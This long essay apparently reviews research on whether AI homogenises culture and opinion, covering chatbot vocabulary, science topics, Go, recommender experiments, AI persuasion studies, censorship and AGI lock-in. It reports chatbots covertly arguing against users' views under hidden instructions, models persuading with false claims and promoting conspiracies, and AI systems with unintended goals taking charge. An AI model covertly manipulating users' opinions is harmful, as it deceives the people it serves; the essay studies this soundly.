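Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of their feedback loop in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over a year through a website other than ChatGPT's own. For most of the analysis, the researchers removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated because they began with the same 75 characters as many others. An AI model extracted 5.4 million concepts, such as "meditation" or "government research", which the researchers arranged in a hierarchy from specific concepts to broader groups. They concentrated on the 2.5 per cent of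 concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, depends on how closely related two randomly chosen concepts are. If *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and *B* is the number in the smallest branch that contains both, the measure is

*D* = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*

It equals 1 if no pair shares any branch smaller than the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it equals 0.5 if the smallest branch shared by each pair contains 1,000 concepts.

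Averaging *T*/*B* makes the measure very sensitive to repetition. Suppose 99 per cent of pairs in the same tree are unrelated, and the other 1 per cent are the same concept mentioned twice. The average of *T*/*B* is then about 10,000, and diversity drops from 1 to 0.33. Many users asking about the same election could therefore lower the score sharply, even if they disagreed about it.

Over the year, diversity in moral, political and religious concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the less capable GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. Users may have learned to take different tasks to different models, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the large gap between the groups on value-laden subjects.

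If the feedback loop exists, diversity should also turn downwards when a new version of a model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one. The researchers tested this at three such dates, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. They fitted one curve to the period before each date and another to the period after it, then looked for an abrupt change in the trend. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times. The other measures mostly showed the same pattern, although one turned upwards at the last GPT-3.5 date.

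Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden break suggests that the new version contributed to it. But a new version may also write longer answers, refuse different requests or handle computer code better, and any of these, rather than feedback, could change what people type next. Comparing these breaks with what happens after a version change that involved no new human data would help separate the explanations.

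The breaks could also have appeared because different people were using the site after each change. To check this, Qiu and colleagues analysed the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for user identity, language, date and other factors. Diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the six results were statistically significant. The p-value for the main measure was 0.07, and the other three ranged from 0.35 to 0.98. The six measures use overlapping data, so their agreement on direction is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent studies would be. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occurred.

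Even a clear drop would show only that people were asking about fewer things. They might have settled on a few uses for the chatbot without changing their beliefs.

### Words from chatbots in everyday speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence of AI's influence than writing, because someone who pastes AI text into an article may not have changed their own vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous". The latest version covers 824,634 episodes published up to April 2026, after software filtered out scripted speech.

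For each word, the researchers built a comparison from other words whose popularity had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after the release. The increase was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, while sports podcasts had a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though only 13 of those increases were statistically clear. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates, they found no such rise.

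They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

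This is good evidence that chatbots change how people speak, but not that they make people speak more alike. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, and a shift towards an uncommon word can increase variety. Suppose speakers choose "explore" 95 per cent of the time and "delve" 5 per cent. If "delve" becomes 44 per cent more common at the expense of "explore", the entropy of their choices rises from 0.29 to 0.37 bits. Entropy would start to fall only after "delve" became more common than "explore".

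Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later dropped below the expected level, by 15 per cent in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent in a sample covering all subjects. By then, many people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less. Either change could explain the fall. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels, but people may still be picking these words up from chatbots, so nobody knows whether they would last without that influence.

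### The range of research topics

In science, the most widely cited evidence of narrowing comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which compared papers that used AI with papers that did not. The study analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together, and then measured how far samples of papers spread across it.

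The papers that used AI covered an area with a diameter 4.63 per cent smaller than the others. They were less spread out in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. These figures compare two kinds of paper, not science before and after AI, and papers that used AI made up only 0.75 per cent of the total. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI drew researchers away from other topics, which this comparison doesn't measure. The abstract nevertheless describes the result as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) likewise reports that the range "has narrowed by 4.63%".

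Part of the gap probably reflects where AI is useful. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used it disproportionately in areas with plenty of data, while funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference. Papers that share a method might also look alike on the map because they use the same technical terms. Comparing AI papers with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would help test this.

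An AI paper and the papers that cite it together cover a slightly wider range of topics than a non-AI paper and its citing papers. But the papers that cite an AI paper cite one another 22 per cent less often. Hao and colleagues argue that researchers are crowding around popular problems without building on each other's work, which makes it more likely that some will unknowingly duplicate each other's work.

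Most of the data predate chatbots, and the most common AI methods in the papers include decades-old statistical techniques, so newer systems might have a different effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI of limited or moderate ability encourages scientists to fill gaps in familiar fields, while sufficiently capable AI encourages more novel research.

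### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers a much longer record of human behaviour, and a fairly clear date when AI became able to beat every player. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 and linked the improvement in play after AlphaGo to players' use of new moves. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports the view that AI helped cause the improvement. Players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

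*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human Go players' moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017, when such software became publicly available. Players' moves may therefore have become more alike even as they became more novel compared with earlier play.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured diversity in the first two moves of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. Players tried 256 different openings, but used them so unevenly that the diversity was equivalent to about 11 equally common openings. Diversity rose in the 1970s and early 1980s, declined after one opening became very popular around 1985, and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It increased moderately after superhuman software arrived. The mix of openings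 changed unusually fast in 2018, but in the most recent years it has changed no faster than before AlphaGo.

AlphaGo cannot have caused a decline that began three decades before it. Beheim points to a change in who played whom, as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. From the early 1990s, internet servers also let people play and teach one another across borders, and large databases let them study the same games. These changes could have reduced diversity without any AI, as mixing did in Axelrod's model when the villagers began to move around.

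The first two moves are a small part of a game, so Beheim's results don't rule out convergence later in the game. Players could choose from a wider range of openings than in 2012 and then follow the software's advice more closely than anyone did at that time.

### One person's variety and everyone's

Companies can run randomised experiments on their own customers, which rules out most other explanations. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) used an experiment on 1.1 million visitors to a large retailer's Canadian website over two weeks in August 2013. A randomly chosen tenth saw a panel of products headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", and another tenth saw a similar panel based on purchases. The rest saw no recommendations.

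Both panels concentrated what the group viewed and bought on fewer types of product. Individual shoppers' choices did not become clearly narrower, but most buyers bought only one item, so the experiment was a weak test of this. Lee and Hosanagar found that the panels led people to explore new kinds of product, but led similar people to the same ones. Niche products sold more with recommendations than without, but popular products gained even more. This kind of recommender relies on what earlier customers viewed or bought, so it rarely suggests products that few people have found.

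An experiment at Spotify had the opposite result. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, about half of them saw ten podcasts that an algorithm picked using their music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

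Personalised recommendations increased the number of podcasts that people played by 29 per cent. Among those who played any, each person's listening was less varied on average, with about 12 per cent lower entropy across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. However, listeners differed more from one another, by 6 per cent on one measure.

As in the writing experiments, the comparison groups help explain the disagreement. The retailer went from no recommendations to ones that favoured popular products. Spotify went from a popularity chart, which showed similar people the same ten podcasts, to personalised lists. If Spotify had compared those lists with no recommendations at all, it might have found convergence too. The studies also used different measures, since the retailer study looked at how sales were distributed across products and the Spotify study looked at the categories each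 person listened to.

### Values across four decades

Average moral and political values in different countries moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, though they should have converged if shared media were making the world's cultures alike. In World Values Survey data from 76 countries, the gaps between countries widened on 27 of 40 questions about such values. Variation between countries in how justifiable people considered homosexuality rose by 141 per cent. In Australia, the share of people who thought children should learn obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent between the first and last surveys, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

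The gaps grew mainly because rich Western countries became more tolerant while many others changed less. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike. Both trends might reflect differences in wealth, religion or politics, and neither is evidence of what would have happened without global media.

The survey did not cover the same countries every time, but values also diverged among the 18 countries that took part at least five times. In a fixed group of 33 countries, the differences in values between countries were larger in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not clearly change between the 2000s and the 2010s, when recommenders became common. Recommenders might have slowed the divergence, but so might many other things. The data also stop at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

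National averages can hide changes within countries. In the survey, people's values became more varied in some countries and less varied in others, with no general trend. In the United States, election surveys show that groups of like-minded citizens moved further apart on political issues between 2008 and 2020. Social media grew rapidly in those years, but experiments that change people's feeds are a better test of whether it was responsible.

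Countries can also move in the same direction without becoming alike. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about what behaviour was appropriate in ordinary situations. Norms had loosened over time but still differed between societies.

### Does the change last, and can people leave?

The Spotify experiment comes closest to testing whether a recommender's effects persist. Holtz and colleagues followed the subscribers for 11 weeks after the experiment ended. The differences between the two groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared, so the new listening habits would have needed continued recommendations to last.

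But the subscribers had very little exposure to the recommendations, which ran for at most two weeks and stopped once a person played or followed a single podcast. In the following months, Spotify also changed how often it showed podcasts on its home page, which makes the later results harder to interpret. People who have relied on a recommender for ten years may have stronger habits, or may have forgotten how to find things without it.

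None of these studies measured how much people would lose by changing their behaviour. Spotify's listeners could easily play something else, and a speaker can drop a fashionable word at any time. Scientists may have more to lose by giving up AI. According to Hao and colleagues, those who use it publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. Some of this difference may arise because ambitious or well-funded scientists are more likely to adopt AI, but an advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. If AI causes even part of that advantage, a scientist who gave it up to protect the variety of research would lose papers and citations, while the whole field would share the benefit.

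Researchers could test this directly by offering randomly chosen people money to give up a recommender or an AI assistant for several months. They could record how much money each person asked for and whether their choices became more varied again. They could also make the same offer to whole offices or groups of friends. If people asked for much less when everyone around them was giving it up too, that would suggest they had kept using it partly because others did, as typists did with QWERTY.

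## How far can a population be steered, and does the effect last?

Spotify's recommender changed what people played without anyone choosing a target. Moving people to a particular opinion and keeping them there is harder. Researchers have tried this by telling chatbots to change people's minds and by rearranging social media feeds, in experiments lasting from a few minutes to six months. Governments have tried for decades with schools, censors and police.

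### Nine minutes with a persuasive chatbot

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a stance the researchers had picked, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinion by about 12 points compared with a control group.

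The researchers also tested the assumption, in the argument from requisite variety, that tailored messages work better. Giving the model information about the person, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for it, increased the effect by less than half a point on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added about two points, while telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. A controller could apparently use much the same approach on nearly everyone.

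Conversations with an AI model were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The chance to answer objections may explain only part of the difference, because the conversations also contained much more text.

By 2026, AI models were beating expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, while 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance moved them by about 8. The AI won over 48 per cent of the people who began by opposing its position. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

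Chatbots can also change beliefs that people hold strongly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which addressed the evidence they had given for it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent. In the first of the two main experiments, it fell by 17 points more than in the control group, and the researchers found no significant fading after ten days or two months.

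In June 2026, *Science* warned readers about errors in this study. As Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the published data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

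The same technique can spread falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. However, a later correction reversed the increase, so a controller that planted a false belief this way would also have to keep people from hearing corrections. It would also need a model that complies, and one of those tested, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

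### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to engage with an argument they had not asked for. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an assistant could persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

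Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The estimate for hidden persuasion was 1 percentage point, which could easily have been due to chance.

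The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, or about 80 in all, but on average only two or three of these touched on the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the people with a biased assistant had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 per cent still never encountered it.

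The rarity of basic income mentions explains only part of the difference. If the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never saw basic income mentioned, their effect on the others was about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were brief, and some of their effect may have faded before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately.

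A company could instead make its chatbot push harder, but users would be more likely to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball, which quickly drew public attention. It would be less conspicuous to influence opinions on subjects that users already raise. When Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had similar hidden instructions, participants' attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

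### How quickly the effect fades

The experiments that questioned people again later give a rough idea of the upkeep that persuasion requires.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media test | 0.17 standard deviations | 60% after three weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | About 10 points | 36–42% after one month |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, first experiment | 17 points | No detectable fading after two months |
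| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

Most of the effect on political opinions disappeared within weeks, but a small part seems to last much longer. If the effect had shrunk by 60 per cent every month, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. It is unclear why the change in the conspiracy believers lasted longer. Perhaps few of them had heard detailed rebuttals before, or fewer people around them were arguing the other way.

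Suppose that each conversation shifts opinion by 10 points and that 40 per cent of any shift remains a month later. With one conversation a month, opinion would eventually be about 17 points above its starting level just after each conversation and about 7 points above it just before the next. For ten million people, this would take 1.5 million hours of conversation a month. AI could hold that many conversations, but people would have to be willing to keep listening, and the tenth conversation would have to work as well as the first, which nobody has shown.

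### Rearranging the feed

Social media gives a controller more opportunities, because many people's feeds already contain political posts. But changing a feed does not necessarily change opinions. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly over three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that showing 23,377 users about a third less content from like-minded sources had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

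A more targeted change had more effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the summer of 2024 in which software re-ranked X users' feeds for a week. Some users saw fewer posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, and others saw more. Among the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

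Longer exposure did not clearly produce a larger effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms designed to show people more constructive content on Facebook, Reddit and X. Over six months, the algorithms reduced hostility between parties among 9,386 users by about 0.03 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree reduction in the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other. These algorithms differed from Piccardi's and worked only on desktop computers, so the two studies are only loosely comparable. But if small daily effects simply added up, six months should have produced a much larger effect than one week did.

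The best evidence that a feed's influence can outlast the feed comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to one or the other for seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among those who had been using the algorithm, turning it off had no detectable effect. Neither change significantly affected partisanship or hostility between parties.

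A likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. That feed would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts for users who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had never switched. A controller could therefore have a lasting influence by changing whom people listen to, even if each message's effect faded.

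This is path dependence, but not yet lock-in, because anyone can unfollow an account with a click. The experiment also compared two different groups instead of turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Users who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that these users may have differed from others in ways the survey missed.

### What years of use might add

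A short experiment can overstate a controller's power because it gives the controller people's full attention, usually keeps opponents out and often measures opinion before the effect has had time to fade. It can also understate that power, because an assistant that someone has used for years may know them well and have their trust, and can influence them on hundreds of subjects. The control group may also have used the same platforms for years, in which case the experiment cannot measure the effects those platforms had already had.

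Most experiments also leave the rest of society unchanged. If one person's feed becomes friendlier to a party, their friends' opinions can pull them back, but if everyone's feed changes, friends may reinforce the shift. People would also post more of what the algorithm rewards. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that Guess and colleagues could not measure how those rewards change opinion.

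The long-run effect of persuasion depends heavily on how fast it fades. If the shift of 0.034 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues measured recurred every eight weeks for ten years and never faded, the 65 shifts would add up to 2.2 standard deviations, enough to transform public opinion. If 60 per cent of the accumulated shift faded in each eight-week period, the total would level off below 0.06. The weekly surveys in that experiment gave no clear sign that the effect was growing, but it was so small that they could easily have missed a trend.

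### Textbooks and censorship

Governments can influence people for much longer than any experiment can, and they can restrict alternatives. China set out the political views it wanted new high-school textbooks to encourage, then introduced the books at different times in different provinces between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones.

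China's new textbooks often had the intended effect. Students who had used them viewed the government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, although the evidence that they behaved differently was mixed. The study compared two official curricula, so it could not measure the total effect of state schooling. It also surveyed students only a few years after they had left school, while the same government was still in power.

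Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone made little difference. Nearly half of the students given access did not use it, and almost none of those who used it spent time on foreign news sites.

The researchers then rewarded some of the students, for several months, for answering quizzes about news that the state censored. These students kept reading such news after the rewards stopped, and their political knowledge, beliefs and intentions changed substantially. They passed on little of what they learned to other students. Chen and Yang concluded that China's censorship might survive even if many more people could get around it.

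Censorship took little effort to maintain in this case because most students were not looking for the information it hid. But once students had become used to reading other sources, they did not return to their old views, so those views did not behave like an attractor.

### What outlasted East Germany

After the East German state collapsed, researchers could study whether the attitudes it had encouraged lasted. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 to compare people from East and West Germany. East Germans were more likely to say that the government should provide financial security for groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. The difference remained after accounting for economic circumstances, and it was larger for older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer.

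The two populations were already becoming more alike. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the difference would disappear within one or two generations, roughly 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the convergence to older people dying and younger people reaching adulthood, and the rest to people changing their minds. The attitudes left by forty-odd years of communist rule therefore lasted for a time after the state stopped reinforcing them, then faded.

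Communist rule may not explain the whole difference. Sascha Becker and colleagues showed in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020) that the regions that became East Germany already had a larger working class and more Communist voters before the Second World War. Many people who disliked the regime also left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If these factors explain part of the difference, the state changed people less than it seems.

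The surviving effect was also much smaller than the regime had wanted. East Germans continued to favour a generous welfare state, which many West Germans also supported, but few remained loyal to the ruling party. In May 1989, the government announced that 98.85 per cent of voters had backed its candidates in local elections. In a free election ten months later, the party's successor won 16.4 per cent.

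### When people hide what they think

Officials had falsified some of the 1989 results, but many voters had also gone along with a ritual they did not believe in. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for when people express a view they don't hold to avoid the consequences of saying what they think. He argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that this can make an unpopular regime look secure until it suddenly falls.

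Each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the risk of speaking out. The risk falls as more people speak out, so each person has a threshold, as in Granovetter's riot, for how many others must do so first. Someone who would once have joined only a protest of 50,000 people may grow angrier about food shortages and become willing to join one of 10,000, but still cheer at the official parade until such a protest takes place. So the population can move much closer to revolt while its public behaviour stays the same.

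The participants in a revolution may not see it coming either. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Kuran reports that 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so quickly, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. People knew their own doubts but not how many others shared them or what those others would do.

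A controller that sees only behaviour can therefore mistake fear for agreement. Suppose that 99 per cent of people publicly support the government in each of two countries. In the first, nearly all of them mean it, while in the second, 30 per cent of the population mean it and 69 per cent are pretending. Publicly expressed opinion has an entropy of 0.08 bits in both countries, but a protest that would fail in the first might spread through the second. Harsher punishment would reduce visible dissent in either country, but the government still would not know how much of its support was sincere.

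Uniformity that begins as pretence can become real. Kuran argues that when people stop voicing an objection, others stop learning about it, so an idea that one generation was afraid to express may never occur to the next. This would reduce both the innovation rate and the effort needed to maintain uniformity. But the process requires keeping out other sources of the idea for decades, which East Germany could not do while most of its people could watch West German television.

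### Listening to private conversations

AI could analyse far more private messages and chatbot conversations than human informers could. If people spoke freely in them, a government could detect feigned support that elections and parades would not reveal. But people would probably stop speaking freely once they knew the government was listening. They would then pretend in private as they do in public, and AI trained on their conversations would have the same problem that Yang found in censored data. Secret surveillance would avoid this for a while, though each arrest based on a private message would give people a reason to suspect it.

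Even knowing people's opinions accurately would not be enough to predict when they would act. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. A report from June 1989 counted about 2,500 active opponents. That autumn, hundreds of thousands of people joined demonstrations, and most had not been on any list of active opponents. Their decisions depended on how many others turned up and whether the police would shoot, which nobody could learn from reading their letters.

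Mistakes would also be common. Suppose that 1 per cent of ten million people are potential dissidents, and an AI system classifies both dissidents and loyal citizens correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would flag 95,000 dissidents along with 495,000 loyal citizens. Punishing everyone flagged could create more opponents than it removed.

Surveillance could still help a government that did not need to identify everyone, because detaining the first few protesters can stop a protest before it spreads. A government could also have a chatbot answer people's doubts as soon as they expressed them. But most of a persuasive conversation's effect on political opinions fades within months, so the chatbot would have to keep returning to the subject without making users so suspicious that they stopped confiding in it.

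## Would far more capable AI change the answer?

Governments have always depended on people who could stop obeying them. In the autumn of 1989, even East Germany's rulers needed police willing to act against the crowds. AI that could do the work of police, soldiers and officials would remove this dependence, so a government might no longer need to persuade anyone.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the strongest case for permanent lock-in, and it relies on this possibility. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. They also use "lock-in"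 differently, to mean a sharp fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the future, whether or not that feature would be hard to change.

### Storing a goal and acting on it

The argument begins with the limits of writing, which preserves a doctrine but not its authors' judgment. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a whole artificial mind, or perhaps a simulated human brain, and ask it about each new case.

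Digital copies can also be used to correct one another. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year, and a majority vote corrects the flipped copies every year. The vote goes wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in 2.3 billion years with 11. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would have to keep its copies far enough apart that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all.

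The institution must then keep acting on the stored goal. Human institutions often fail at this when one leader succeeds another. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop Egyptians worshipping any god except Aten, but after his death they gradually went back to the old religion. AI officials would not have to die or retire, but they would have to keep learning about the world, which might change their goals, as it does with people.

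Finnveden and colleagues propose giving the most authority to the systems that have learned least since their creation. For a difficult decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each one the facts in a different order and compare their verdicts. It would frequently reset the systems that do everyday work, and less experienced copies would supervise any that needed long memories. If an argument kept turning copies against the original goal, the institution could ban that argument. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology to prevent new kinds of situations.

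All this requires a way to give AI the intended goal. This is the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could ban more capable but less reliable systems. If even the easier version proves impossible to solve, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge.

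Finally, the institution has to survive. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse without recovery. At that rate, a human civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. An AI-run institution could do better by storing enough energy to run for years without sunlight and spreading its equipment around the world.

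It could also watch everyone. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, so assigning one AI to each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. After two decades at the slower rate, the same surveillance would cost about $19 trillion a year, and after one decade at the faster rate about $2 trillion.

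Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and survival solid. They are less certain that AI systems would keep to their goals, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a few million years on Earth, because a society that accepted complete stagnation could last that long.

### From ten years to a million

In the Forethought essay mentioned at the start, MacAskill adds other ways for power and values to persist. Rulers might live indefinitely, or copy their minds and staff the police and army with the copies. People might edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics. Once inventors had discovered nearly everything, new technology would no longer upset the existing order. Competition might also end, either because one power dominated the world or because defence became so much easier than attack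 that every power kept what it had.

Immortality may add little on its own. Finnveden and colleagues mention an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that if dictators didn't age, they would stay in power only about four years longer on average. Immortality would matter much more for a ruler who was already secure against coups, revolts and invasions.

MacAskill also argues that rulers could extend their security in stages. A world government that was safe for ten years could use the time to make itself safe for the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For the government to last, its yearly risk of losing power has to fall faster than the periods lengthen. Seventeen periods would cover more than a million years, but a government with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each would have only a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. If the risk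 started at 10 per cent and halved with each new period, the chance of survival would be about 81 per cent.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. Cutting the variance by a third would be like learning that the odds were about 79 to 21. That would be a large change for one century, but it would leave much undecided. The figure is MacAskill's own judgment, not the result of a model, and it doesn't directly predict how varied people's behaviour will be.

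### Fixed rules and changing people

None of these arguments requires people to be alike. An AI-run institution could enforce a constitution that guaranteed elections and freedom of worship, while citizens changed their religion, clothes and music as often as they liked. People would behave in very diverse ways, but nobody could repeal the constitution. If star systems were easy to defend, thousands of different regimes could last side by side, much as villages with nothing in common do in Axelrod's model.

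Authoritarian governments often restrict ideas because ideas can turn their own supporters against them. Finnveden and colleagues think that if loyal AI did those supporters' jobs, a governing institution would have little need to control what everyone else thought. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it or settling parts of space beyond its control.

Preventing only the most dangerous acts would take far less intervention than keeping a whole population uniform. If 1 per cent of eight billion people tried something new each year, a controller enforcing uniformity would have to bring 80 million people a year back into line. If one person in ten million tried to build a dangerous weapon each year, a controller preventing only that would have to stop 800. It could leave everyone else alone, though it would have to stop nearly all of those 800.

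Locked institutions would fix behaviour too if the stored goal were about behaviour, such as making everyone honour a particular religion. They might also have to control ideas if certain arguments could make their AI officials disloyal, though Finnveden and colleagues think this unlikely.

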